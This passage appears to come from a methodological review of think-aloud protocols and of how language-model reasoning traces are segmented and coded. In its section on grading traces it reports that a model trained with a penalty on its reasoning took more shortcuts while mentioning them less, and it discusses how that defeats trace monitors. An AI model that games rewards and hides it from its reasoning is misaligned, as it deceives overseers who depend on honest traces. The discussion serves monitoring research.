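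One task was to add three three-digit numbers mentally, working from right to left. Another was to solve five-letter anagrams, such as GORRI (rigor). A third was to choose the better of two gambles, such as a 0.32 chance of winning $6.90 or a 0.54 chance of winning $4.30. The instructions asked for the higher expected payoff, so a careful person would multiply each chance by its prize and compare $2.21 with $2.32. The last task used Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the pattern in a grid of figures and choose the missing one.

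Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that thinking aloud should not affect how people solve anagrams or choose between gambles, except perhaps by slowing them down, because their thoughts are already in verbal form. An effect on addition was more likely, because people have to hold partial results in short-term memory while they talk. Russo and colleagues thought thinking aloud might also affect how people solve Raven's matrices, because they must turn pictures into words.

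| Task | Effect on accuracy expected from the theory | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | None | Up by 0.20 | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Anagrams | None | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Mental addition | Possibly worse | Down by 0.14 | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Possibly changed | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

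People took longer on every task when they thought aloud, though the difference was statistically significant only for gambles and anagrams. The theory had allowed for the loss of accuracy on addition and the slower anagrams, but not for the gain in accuracy on gambles, which is the main evidence against it. The result for Raven's matrices is less of a problem for the theory than Russo and colleagues suggest, because Ericsson and Simon expected putting pictures into words to slow people down rather than change their reasoning.

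The gambles result is tentative because it compares small groups. Each student did each task in only one condition, so six people thought aloud and six others stayed silent. Each group solved 270 problems, and the analysis accounted for each person's overall performance, but it could not fully separate the effect of thinking aloud from the chance that one group had a few people who were especially good at multiplying.

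Russo and colleagues suggest four possible causes of reactivity: talking uses up mental resources, hearing oneself helps with remembering partial results, reporting gives people a chance to reflect on their strategy, and people try harder when someone can hear their mistakes. They think the last may explain the results for gambles. Multiplying decimals is tedious, and people can easily save effort by, say, just comparing the two prizes, but someone who thinks aloud has to take that shortcut where the experimenter can hear it. Of the 16 combinations of task and reporting method, thinking aloud about gambles was the only one in which people became both significantly slower and significantly more accurate, as they would if they had started doing the multiplication. Russo and colleagues call this explanation speculation, and they did not design their experiment to test it.

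If they are right, the protocols could have reported people's reasoning accurately and still been misleading. A coder would have found plenty of real multiplication in them, but people choosing between gambles in private would have multiplied less.

Reporting can also change people's thinking without changing their accuracy or speed. Russo and colleagues cite a study of consumer choice by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people who thought aloud chose the same products as people who did not, but organised their comparisons more by product attribute and less by brand. A silent control group can therefore show that reporting had an effect, but similar scores don't rule one out.

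### Reports given afterwards

In the retrospective conditions, students solved each problem in silence and then said what they had been thinking. Some could see only their answer while they spoke, and others only the original problem. Another condition replayed their eye movements, but they had to explain why they had looked where they did, which invites theorising. Russo and colleagues coded the statements in 448 protocols by type, such as perceptions, early inferences and final inferences. One person did the coding and another checked a tenth of it. Reliability ranged from 0.76 for gambles to 0.93 for addition.

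People who saw only their answer left out much of their reasoning. On Raven's matrices, they made 4.6 statements per problem, while people who thought aloud made 17.7. On addition problems, they reported 82% fewer early inferences but only 30% fewer final ones, possibly because early steps resemble one another and are easy to forget, while the last step leads to an answer they could still see.

Seeing the original problem had a different effect. On addition, people then made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 when people reported while doing the sums. (The article's text describes this as a 32% decrease, but its own table shows a 32% increase.) Some of the extra steps may be errors of commission, since people can look at a column of digits and work out what they must have done. But they may also be genuine steps that people had no time to mention while adding, which would mean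 the concurrent reports were incomplete. Russo and colleagues had no perfect record of the thinking to check either kind of report against, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out either explanation.

Expecting to report can also change performance. Some of the retrospective conditions differed from the silent one in accuracy or speed, even though people said nothing until they had finished. Russo and colleagues suggest that people may work more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves, or may memorise a few steps so they have something to report.

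### Later evidence from people

In a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 comparisons with silent control groups, from studies with nearly 3,500 participants. When researchers asked people only to think aloud, the pooled effect on performance was a correlation of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they asked people to explain their thinking, performance improved. Ericsson and Simon had made the same distinction in 1980, separating Levels 1 and 2 (thinking aloud) from Level 3 (explaining).

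The meta-analysis is the best evidence that plain thinking aloud is usually harmless, but an average effect near zero can also arise when gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In Russo and colleagues' data, thinking aloud raised accuracy on one task and lowered it on another, but had no significant effect when averaged over all four tasks. Fox, Ericsson and Best found that the effect did not depend on whether a task was mainly visual, but a researcher usually wants to know the effect on one particular task.

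Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs, each with three variables. Students who studied each graph in silence and then explained it did significantly better than students who thought aloud, even though everything they needed was on the page and talking should have put little strain on memory. Two other groups also thought aloud, one without the experimenter in the room and one with a spoken summary at the end, and both did about as badly as the ordinary think-aloud group. The experimenter's presence therefore probably doesn't explain the difference.

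Ali and Peebles say their results "definitively demonstrate" reactivity, which is too strong a claim for groups of 15. Their scoring is also a concern because they coded what students said, which was a finished explanation in the silent group but a running commentary in the others. A student might have understood a graph and still left an unclear transcript. The group that added a summary partly answers this objection. The two coders agreed on about 90% of the trials they both scored, but with only two categories (correct and incorrect), much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

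The other study found a benefit. As *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* reports, Fox and Neil Charness compared 30 younger with 31 older adults in 2010 and found that thinking aloud improved the older adults' scores on a short form of Raven's matrices but had no effect on other tasks. They got the same result with another 30 older adults, whose mean age was 73. The gains were 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations, very large for an instruction to talk. Russo and colleagues had found no significant change on Raven's matrices among students, so a control group of students would have wrongly suggested that thinking aloud doesn't change older people's scores on the test.

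The largest recent comparison is in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, by Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They recruited 640 people online to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and 60 others to play silently. Players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The silent group solved 53% of problems, and the think-aloud group solved 49% of the same problems (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7 (p = 0.008).

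The four-point difference in accuracy narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). Very roughly, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a loss of eight percentage points. The two results may also be connected. Players had three minutes per problem, so anything that slowed them down would make them solve fewer problems, even if they were thinking in the same way.

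Wurgaft and colleagues therefore tested whether talking changed how people searched for a solution. If it had, some problems should have become relatively harder and others relatively easier. Success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79 between the two groups, which was not significantly different from the 0.83 correlation between two halves of the think-aloud group. The same problems tended to be hard in both groups, as we would expect if thinking aloud mainly took time.

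The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game. They could not apply the same filter to people who had not been asked to speak, so the groups may have differed in more than whether they talked. They also used software that told people to say more whenever they went quiet for too long. Russo and colleagues advise keeping such prompts to a minimum because losing part of a report is better than disturbing the thinking.

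### Asking a model for a trace

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. They gave the leading models of the time six tasks that people do worse on when they think verbally, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

On three of the tasks, writing a trace generally made the models less accurate as well. In one, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first (guessing would give 50%). Most of the other models also got worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. Models also got worse at recognising faces, another task that people tend to do worse at when they describe things in words.

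The third task shows most clearly how a trace can change a model's method. The model had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned all ten labels in an average of 2.9 passes through the list. When it reasoned first, it needed 12.5, and it often failed to learn them all within the limit of 15. Its accuracy stuck at about eight out of ten, the number of vehicles that fitted the general rule. A strongly worded instruction to match licence plates removed the disadvantage. Anyone coding the traces would have described GPT-4o as looking for general rules, which poorly describes how it did the task without a trace.

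Results on the other three tasks were mixed, and the effect of reasoning before answering depends on the task, as it does in people. For example, reasoning first improved GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical inconsistencies from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences.

Liu and colleagues could not switch off reasoning in o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, so they compared it with GPT-4o answering directly. They found a gap of 36.3 percentage points on the hidden-rules task. This gap is hard to interpret because it combines the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the two models.

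Turning off the thinking mode in newer models doesn't reliably stop them from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Another model judged whether the text before each answer contained an actual inference or only a restatement, a relevant fact or filler. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer helped more. Across the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, the share of open-ended responses that contained only an answer rose from almost none to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

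Most answers meant to be silent are not, which makes a silent control group hard to build. Keeping only the silent answers would not solve this, because models may comply more often on easy questions, which would skew the sample. A control is more feasible for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where models complied more often and their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Lei and colleagues make no claim about what happens inside a model that writes only its answer.

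The more basic difficulty is that a person who stops talking can keep thinking as before, but a model that stops writing loses its working memory. If the model's accuracy then falls, it was probably relying partly on the trace to reach its answers, which is a reason to take the trace more seriously as evidence. Russo and colleagues would have read the same difference in accuracy between people who reported their thinking and people who didn't as a sign that reporting had interfered with the thinking.

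This kind of reactivity is often harmless for a monitor. If a model writes a trace whenever people use it, then reasoning with a trace is the process the monitor needs to know about. Reactivity can cause problems when researchers use traces from one way of running a model to draw conclusions about another, as in the vehicle task. It can also cause problems when researchers add their own reporting instructions, such as asking a model to name the skill it uses at every step. In this second case, researchers do have a good control. They can run the same model on the same problems with its ordinary trace and see whether the extra instruction changes its accuracy or method.

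### Grading the trace

None of these experiments rewarded or punished people or models for what they reported. Russo and colleagues paid their students for correct answers. If they had instead deducted two cents whenever a student mentioned taking a shortcut, some students would have stopped taking shortcuts, while others would have kept taking them without mentioning it. A coder reading the transcripts could not have told the two groups apart.

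Developers can create the same incentive by accident. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends partly on the trace, training can raise it by changing what the model does or what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

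*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, even though the traces looked much better.

A rough calculation shows how much these measures differ. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and mentioned about 89 of them. If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end and mentioned about 80. Mentioned shortcuts fell by only a tenth, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A coding scheme based on keywords would have misleadingly recorded a 61% fall even though the model was taking more shortcuts. Coding whether each trace disclosed a shortcut would have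 been more accurate, but even a perfect coder could have found only 64% of the shortcuts at the end of training, down from 89% at the start. Intercoder agreement would not have revealed this problem, since two coders can agree perfectly that a trace mentions no shortcut even when the model took one.

In a comparable run that serves as a rough control, made after Google had removed the grader's access to the traces, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a much more likely cause than some general effect of training. The evidence is limited because it comes from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. The figures for silent shortcuts also depend on how well Google could recognise a shortcut from the solution alone. Other experiments on training against traces have given inconsistent results, and mild pressure has sometimes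 improved behaviour. But no level of pressure is known to be safe in general, and a developer who relied only on the traces would not notice when the pressure had become too strong.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the likely consequences. Developers might fail to notice that a model games its training, or might see bad behaviour and wrongly conclude from a misleading trace that it was unintentional. If they then use that model's traces to start training the next model, it could inherit part of the problem. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic relied little on traces in its risk report, so keeping them informative was not one of its top priorities. The mistake would be more serious for a developer whose safety case depended on reading traces.

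Dragan and Popa give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same rule should apply to the labels from any coding scheme that people want to keep using for monitoring. A developer who never uses the labels as a penalty could still easily break the rule by accident, for example by letting a grader see the trace or by removing every example labelled as a shortcut from the next model's training data. Choosing between finished models by how rarely a monitor flags them also favours models that reveal less in their reasoning, though this pressure is weaker because it involves a few decisions rather than many thousands of training updates.

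Developers can still penalise shortcuts if they detect them in the solution or the model's actions. This requires a separate set of labels, which coders should assign without seeing the trace. Developers can then use both sets to calculate the proportion of known shortcuts that the traces mention, and track it during training. If flagged traces become rarer while that proportion holds steady, the model is probably taking fewer shortcuts. If the proportion falls, as it did at Google, at least part of the apparent improvement comes from the model leaving shortcuts out of its traces.

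## Dividing a trace into steps and linking them

Researchers must decide what makes up one step before they can count the shortcuts, checks or plans in a trace. Newell and Simon defined a step by how it changed what a person knew. They drew the steps as a problem behaviour graph, in which each node is a state of knowledge (everything the person has worked out so far) and each line between nodes is an operation that adds to or revises that knowledge.

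Many of their protocols came from cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for digits. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, people are told at the start that D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1 = R, so R must be odd. Each result adds a node to the graph, from left to right across the page. When the person abandons an idea or goes back over a column, the graph returns to the earlier state and starts a new branch underneath.

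Drawing such graphs by hand is slow. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) described a program, PAS-I, that drew them automatically for this kind of puzzle. It searched each segment for key words and turned them into statements such as "G equals 1". It then combined neighbouring segments, so that "G is 1" followed by a mention of 2 became "G is 1 or 2". Finally, it filled in gaps, on the assumption that everything a person knows about the puzzle comes from some earlier operation. If someone said R was 7 without explaining why, PAS-I searched for a calculation that could have produced the 7, such as adding D = 5 and G = 2 in the left-hand column.

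The finished graph could therefore contain steps that nobody had spoken. Adding them may be sensible when coding a person's reasoning, since the person presumably reached the 7 through some unspoken step. It would be a bad rule for coding a model's trace, because filling in missing steps hides gaps that a monitor needs to detect.

Before PAS-I analysed a transcript, people divided it into "topic segments" that each dealt with one thing. Waterman and Newell guessed that simple rules about grammar, pauses and the letters and digits mentioned would divide one person's protocol about 75% correctly, but they did not test this. Dividing a punctuated transcript looked "almost too easy" to them, because the typist had heard the pauses, understood the meaning and already marked many of the divisions with commas and full stops. They had planned to automate the whole analysis before adapting it to work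 alongside people, but two years later *PAS-II* (Waterman and Newell, 1973) presented an interactive successor that was no longer limited to one kind of puzzle.

### Choosing a segment

*Segmenting the Data*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Achieving Reliability*, recommends dividing the whole transcript before labelling any of it. Coders who do both at once must decide where a passage ends while deciding what it is about, and their results vary more. Percentages are also hard to interpret if one segment is a few sentences long and another fills two pages.

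A clause has a subject and a predicate, so "I ran to the store because we needed flour" contains two clauses. A T-unit is a main clause together with everything that depends on it, which makes the same sentence a single T-unit. Larger units include the topic and the episode, which is a stretch of text with one overall purpose. Michelene Chi's 1997 guide to quantifying verbal data covers a similar range, from propositions to episodes, and ties the choice to the research question.

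If segments are too small, coders must guess the labels from fragments, and they count one check three times if it is spread over three segments. If segments are too large, a single segment may contain both a plan and a check. With a rule such as "if you see a check, label it Check", coders know which label to use, but they undercount plans.

*Segmenting the Data* argues that coders who use grammatical rules don't need to test whether they agree on boundaries, since any differences will come from tiredness or inattention. It also cites Neuendorf's advice to test boundaries separately whenever coders identify the segments themselves, which few studies do. A simple rule can also exclude relevant segments. In the chapter's example, a researcher studying jokes first defined a joke as a set of comments organised around one target, which took a lot of judgment, and then switched to comments that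 made the audience laugh. Coders can easily agree about laughter, but the new definition leaves out every joke that nobody laughed at.

Speech can also be too broken up to divide by grammatical rules. *Analysis of Meaning Construction*, a coding manual based on Langer's 1986 work, covers what people say when they think aloud as they read and write. A segment is any remark that expresses an idea, usually a T-unit, but people pause so often that the researcher has to judge where each remark ends. Coders then assign each remark to one of 13 reasoning operations, such as asking a question, forming a hypothesis or evaluating an idea.

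Agreement on individual remarks averaged 0.84, while reliability for the total scores of whole protocols averaged 0.97. Totals can match even when the labels don't, because disagreements can cancel out. If one coder labels two remarks "question" and "hypothesis" and another labels them the other way around, both still report one of each. The 0.97 figure applies to a study of how often people form hypotheses, but a monitor that acts on a single sentence depends on the 0.84 figure.

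### Steps as moves in a game

When a puzzle has simple rules, researchers can define steps without dividing the text, so it doesn't matter where sentences begin and end. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for the Game of 24 players they had compared with a silent group, representing the players' reasoning as graphs. Each node is the set of numbers still available. Suppose a player has the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 6 and says, "Six fours are 24, no, I'd have a six and a two left. Six and six, 12, four take away two is two, times 12." Adding the sixes leads from {2, 4, 6, 6} to {2, 4, 12}, subtracting leads to {2, 12}, and multiplying leads to {24}.

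The researchers automated the process in stages. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model then wrote a short program for each transcript that built the graph, using ten examples the researchers had coded themselves. Software checked each graph for mistakes, such as a move that used a number the player no longer had, and returned faulty ones to the model for correction up to five times. (This may sometimes have "corrected" a player's own slip in arithmetic.)

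To compare two coders, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the graph edit distance, which is the number of nodes and edges one would have to add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other. They divided it by the larger of the two node counts plus the larger of the two edge counts, so that graphs of different sizes were comparable. In the example, one coder might leave out "six fours are 24" because the player dropped the idea at once, while another includes it as a false start. The first coder's graph has four nodes and three edges, and the second's has five nodes and four edges. They differ by one node and one edge, so the normalized distance is 2/(5 + 4) = 0.22. The measure reflects disagreement about what counts as a step as well as about what the step was.

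Two of the researchers coded the same 50 trials by hand, which took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that rate, all 4,947 trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74. All seven models the researchers tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped a good deal for the best models. The models' coding is accurate enough for comparing large groups of players, but any single graph could be wrong.

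### ReasoningFlow's segments and links

Most reasoning traces have no list of legal moves, so coders must go back to dividing the text. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as one segment unless its clauses have different functions. It divides "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" at the second comma, because the model works out an answer in the first part and says it should check in the second. It then gives each segment one of eight labels.

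| Label | What the segment does |
|---|---|
| Planning | States what to do next |
| Fact | Supplies outside knowledge, such as a theorem or a constant |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier segments |
| Restatement | Repeats the problem or an earlier segment |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false |
| Example | Gives a concrete case of a general idea |
| Reflection | Expresses an opinion or feeling about earlier segments |
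| Conclusion | Answers the question |

Coders also link segments with 14 types of edge, which always run from earlier text to later text.

| Family | Types of edge |
|---|---|
| Reason | infer (premise to result), execute (plan to the step that carries it out), restate, elaborate-fact (general fact to specific one), exemplify |
| Plan | proceed (motive to plan), verify (result to a plan to check it), decompose (plan to smaller plan), backtrack (plan to alternative plan) |
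| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain (segment to a remark that approves, rejects or doubts it) |
| Validate | support (claim to an independent result that agrees), attack (claim to a later one that contradicts it) |

Suppose a problem states that x + 5 = 22. An infer edge runs from the equation to "Therefore, x should be 17", which is a Reasoning step, or a Conclusion if the problem asked for x. A verify edge runs from that step to "but I should double-check", which is a Planning step. If the trace continues "17 + 5 is 22. Looks good", an execute edge runs from the Planning step to "17 + 5 is 22", and a positive edge runs from "x should be 17" to "Looks good", which is a Reflection step.

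None of the eight labels means "check". The sum used for checking is labelled Reasoning, and only its links show its purpose. Thought Anchors, a 2025 scheme that labels whole sentences, instead labels every sentence in a check of the solution "self-checking". The two schemes could therefore produce very different counts of checks for the same trace, even if neither set of coders made a mistake.

### Agreement on labels and on boundaries

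Four of the researchers hand-coded 31 traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, solved problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Two of them coded each trace independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.885 for the segment labels and 0.919 for the edges, both above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80.

The agreement figure for edges covers 122,630 pairs of segments. The coders decided whether each pair was linked and, if so, by which type of link. If the hand-coded traces had about as many links per segment as the larger set that Lee and colleagues coded automatically, roughly 98% of pairs had none. Coders would often agree by chance with so few links, but alpha corrects for this, so 0.919 is a strong result.

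The automatic coders did less well. Lee and colleagues measured their accuracy with F1, which combines the share of a coder's labels that are correct with the share of the gold labels that it finds. Google's Gemini models had the best scores, 0.865 for segments and 0.646 for edges. F1 and alpha are on different scales, but the researchers also calculated alpha between the models and the people. It was 0.82 for segments, fairly close to the human figure, but only 0.68 for edges, which is barely enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. When one person corrected a sample of the automatic coding, F1 rose to 0.909 for segments and 0.869 for edges. The researchers acknowledge that this is an easier test, since a reviewer may accept labels that they would not have chosen.

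The human agreement figures are also limited because the coders wrote the scheme and may have shared an understanding of it that the codebook did not contain. More importantly for segmentation, one author divided all the traces beforehand and gave everyone the same segments, so the alphas measure agreement on labels and links but not on segment boundaries.

Placing those boundaries takes judgment. The automatic coder's instructions are to split a sentence when a general fact comes before the reasoning based on it ("Since the speed of light is 299,752,258m/s", followed by a calculation of energy), but to leave it whole when the premise follows the conclusion. Reversing the order of a sentence can therefore turn two steps into one. Another rule is to split at a colon if the two sides are clearly a plan and its implementation. A coder must already have a label in mind to apply that rule, although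 *Segmenting the Data* recommends deciding where to split separately from which label to apply.

Researchers can test boundaries by having two people divide the same unmarked text and treating each possible boundary as a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a trace has 200 gaps between words. Coder A marks 20 as boundaries and coder B marks 24, and 18 of these coincide. Neither coder marks 174 of the gaps, so they agree on 192 of 200, or 96%, and kappa is 0.80. But nobody would end a segment at most of those gaps. If we count only the 40 gaps with punctuation, and all the marked boundaries fall there, the coders agree on 32 of 40 and kappa drops to 0.60, even though their marks are the same. A study should therefore report which gaps it counted. For ReasoningFlow, counting only the punctuated gaps would be fairer, since its instructions forbid splitting anywhere else.

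Lee and colleagues compared the automatic coder's boundaries with the human ones. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one side had split a sentence further than the other, and the automatic coder split further in 64.2% of those cases. These percentages don't measure how common mismatches were. The researchers judged from examples that the overall shape of the graph stayed intact. This is plausible, because splitting one step into two linked steps leaves the route to the answer much the same, though it can affect counts much more.

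### How the segment changes the count

Suppose pens cost £3 and notebooks cost £5, nine items cost £35, and a model has to find the number of notebooks. This trace is invented:

> Nine pens would cost £27. The bill is £8 more.
>
> Swapping a pen for a notebook adds £2, so there must be 4 notebooks. Four notebooks cost £20, five pens cost £15, that makes £35, and the bill was £35, so it works.

Only the last sentence checks anything.

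| Segment | Segments in the trace | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 50% |
| Sentence | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Clause | 9 | 5 | 56% |

The paragraph figure depends on how the codebook treats a paragraph that contains both new work and a check. The sentence figure depends on the model's punctuation. If the model had ended each clause of its last sentence with a full stop, five of eight sentences would be checks, or 63%. Two models could therefore differ in their measured share of checking only because one uses commas where the other uses full stops, even if the coders agreed on every label.

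Measuring the share of words avoids some of this. The check takes up 19 of the 43 words, or 44%, and splitting it further would not change that. Wordy checks would still count for more than concise ones, and a paragraph that mixes two functions would still need a rule for how to code it. A comparison between models is more convincing if it holds for at least two segment sizes.

### Findings from the linked traces

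Lee and colleagues used the automatic coders on 1,260 traces from five models, covering competition maths, science questions and debate topics. The reasoning models structured their traces similarly. On a measure where 0 means identical, the difference between two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, was 0.083, while the difference between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, was 0.010.

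Dividing traces into fine segments also revealed checks that paragraph-based schemes tend to miss. The reasoning models checked a step partway through a solution an average of 19.1 times per trace and a finished answer 6.1 times. When they explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the new versions were right, compared with 64% of the originals.

Remarks such as "This seems off" also gave some indication of whether a step was correct. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the remark was approving, 66.2% when it expressed doubt and 45.6% when it rejected the step. Another model labeled the steps as correct or incorrect, and when people reviewed a sample of the errors it had flagged, about a fifth were not errors.

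Of the reasoning models' errors, 79.6% never fed into a final answer, 6.0% still led to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. This finding depends on the links between steps more than any other. A model might make an error and then abandon that approach, for example, so a monitor that treated every mistaken step as a sign of a wrong answer would raise many false alarms.

But a coder who misses a link can make an error look unused, and the automatic coding was least reliable at identifying links. People examined 30 errors coded as unused and attributed only 10% of them to a missing link. When GPT-5.1 recoded DeepSeek-R1's maths traces, the share of errors coded as unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. Both codings therefore support the conclusion that most errors go unused, but the estimate of how many do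 harm depends heavily on which model identifies the links.

### Links in the text and in the computation

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the links match how the steps influence one another inside a model. They used a method from Thought Anchors that blocks the model's access to one step and measures how much its predictions of the words in a later step change. If the text links two steps, blocking the earlier one should usually have a large effect on the later one.

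For the two models the researchers tested, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, the size of this effect predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step depends on the ones just before it. They then examined 30 pairs of steps with very strong effects but no link. Coding errors explained only 23.3% of these mismatches. In the rest, the steps had no connection in the text or only an indirect one.

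The blocking method has weaknesses. If a trace states a result twice, blocking one copy may change little because the model can still use the other. Lee and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that distance between steps adds noise. The experiment therefore gives little support to the links as descriptions of the computation, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. An infer edge records that the text presents one step as following from another. Similarly, an "unused" error is one that the text never builds on, though it may still have influenced the answer.

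## Schoenfeld's episodes, from students' tapes to model traces

Lee and colleagues wrote their eight labels for model traces, but Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, devised his scheme to analyse recordings of students solving problems. AI researchers have since adapted it to label more than 400,000 sentences written by models.

### Time-lines of students and a mathematician

Schoenfeld wanted to explain why students fail to solve problems even when they know enough mathematics to do so. *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Schoenfeld, 1981) examines what he called the "managerial" side of problem solving, such as choosing an approach or deciding to abandon one. He divided each recorded session into episodes, which are stretches of time spent on one of six activities: reading the problem, analysing it, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying.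 He then drew the session as a timeline, with the activities down the side and the minutes along the bottom. The categories came from both theory and the tapes, and Schoenfeld (2013) describes the work as a decade of going back and forth between theoretical ideas and data.

Slides from Schoenfeld's talk *Learning to Think Mathematically* show a typical attempt. Two students had to place three points on a circle to make the triangle with the largest area, and to justify their answer. They guessed that the triangle should be equilateral and began to calculate its area. Twenty minutes later they were still calculating. When Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, they couldn't say.

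In his 1992 review *Learning to think mathematically*, Schoenfeld reports having more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened. The main finding is how often they never reconsidered, since his further point, that a wrong first choice guarantees failure unless the students reverse it, is close to true by definition. A mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem instead spent more than half his time making sense of it, and started to implement an approach only when he was sure of his direction.

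Schoenfeld's discussion of the time-lines gives no figure for how well two coders agreed on them, although someone had to judge which attempts belonged in the 60%. Scott (1994) credited the method with insights into how novices and experts control their work, but noted that Schoenfeld had offered few examples. At least in the examples above, the students worked in pairs, so they were partly talking to each other, which Ericsson and Simon would not have counted as thinking aloud.

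The mathematician's time-line also has a row of small triangles, which mark the moments when he commented on his own progress. Once he said he didn't know where to start, and then analysed the problem for two minutes. Later he said he needed only one particular technique to finish, and then carried it out. For Schoenfeld, monitoring meant both keeping track of progress and acting on the result. Monitoring later became a seventh category, and its meaning changed when researchers applied the scheme to models.

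### The first adaptation to a model

In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected DeepSeek-R1's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They labelled 38 of the responses by hand, two for each of the test's 19 skills. The 38 responses contained 3,087 sentences in 915 paragraphs.

An episode in Schoenfeld's sense can last for minutes, and a model can write several kinds of sentence within one. Li and colleagues therefore labelled both paragraphs and sentences. They labelled each paragraph General (the main attempt at a solution), Explore or Verify, and gave each sentence one of the seven episode labels. A sentence that planned how to check an answer could then be labelled Plan within a Verify paragraph, so annotators did not have to choose between the two labels.

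Two of the researchers each labelled five responses with a draft of the codebook, which they called a guidebook, and then revised the unclear parts. Three trained annotators then labelled the rest. The finished guidebook lists sentences that coders easily mislabel. Four of them begin with "Wait", and each gets a different label. One is Explore because it tentatively suggests where two lines cross and ends with "right?". "Wait, let me make sure" is Verify. "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" is Analyse because it is a small check in the middle of other work. "Wait, perhaps the description is a bit confusing" is Monitor.

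Such examples are useful, but some contradict the definitions. The definition of Analyse excludes concrete calculations, which belong to Implement. Yet the list gives Analyse as the right label for a sentence that calculates the slope of a line from two points. A coder who follows the guidebook's definition will therefore disagree with one who follows its example.

### ThinkARM and its guidebook

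Later in 2025, some of the same researchers at the University of Maryland scaled the method up. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework called ThinkARM and applied it to 15 models, each solving the same 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The 1,500 responses contained 410,991 sentences, which GPT-5 labelled in batches. For each batch, GPT-5 received the guidebook, the problem and the earlier sentences with their labels, and had to give a short reason for every label.

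The researchers added an eighth category to the scheme, Answer, for sentences that state a solution to the whole problem, because training teaches models to commit to an answer in a set format and Schoenfeld's episodes had no category for this. They also dropped the paragraph labels and labeled only single sentences, which they describe as a trade-off that makes large comparisons simpler. They don't claim that this is the better way to divide a trace.

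Much of the new guidebook is about telling similar categories apart.

| Close pair | Rule |
|---|---|
| Analyse or Implement | A concrete calculation, or a conclusion drawn from one, is Implement. General reasoning about the problem is Analyse. |
| Plan or Explore | A commitment to a next step is Plan. A tentative suggestion ("Maybe we can try...") is Explore. |
| Plan or Verify | "Let's double-check" is Verify, although it announces a next step. |
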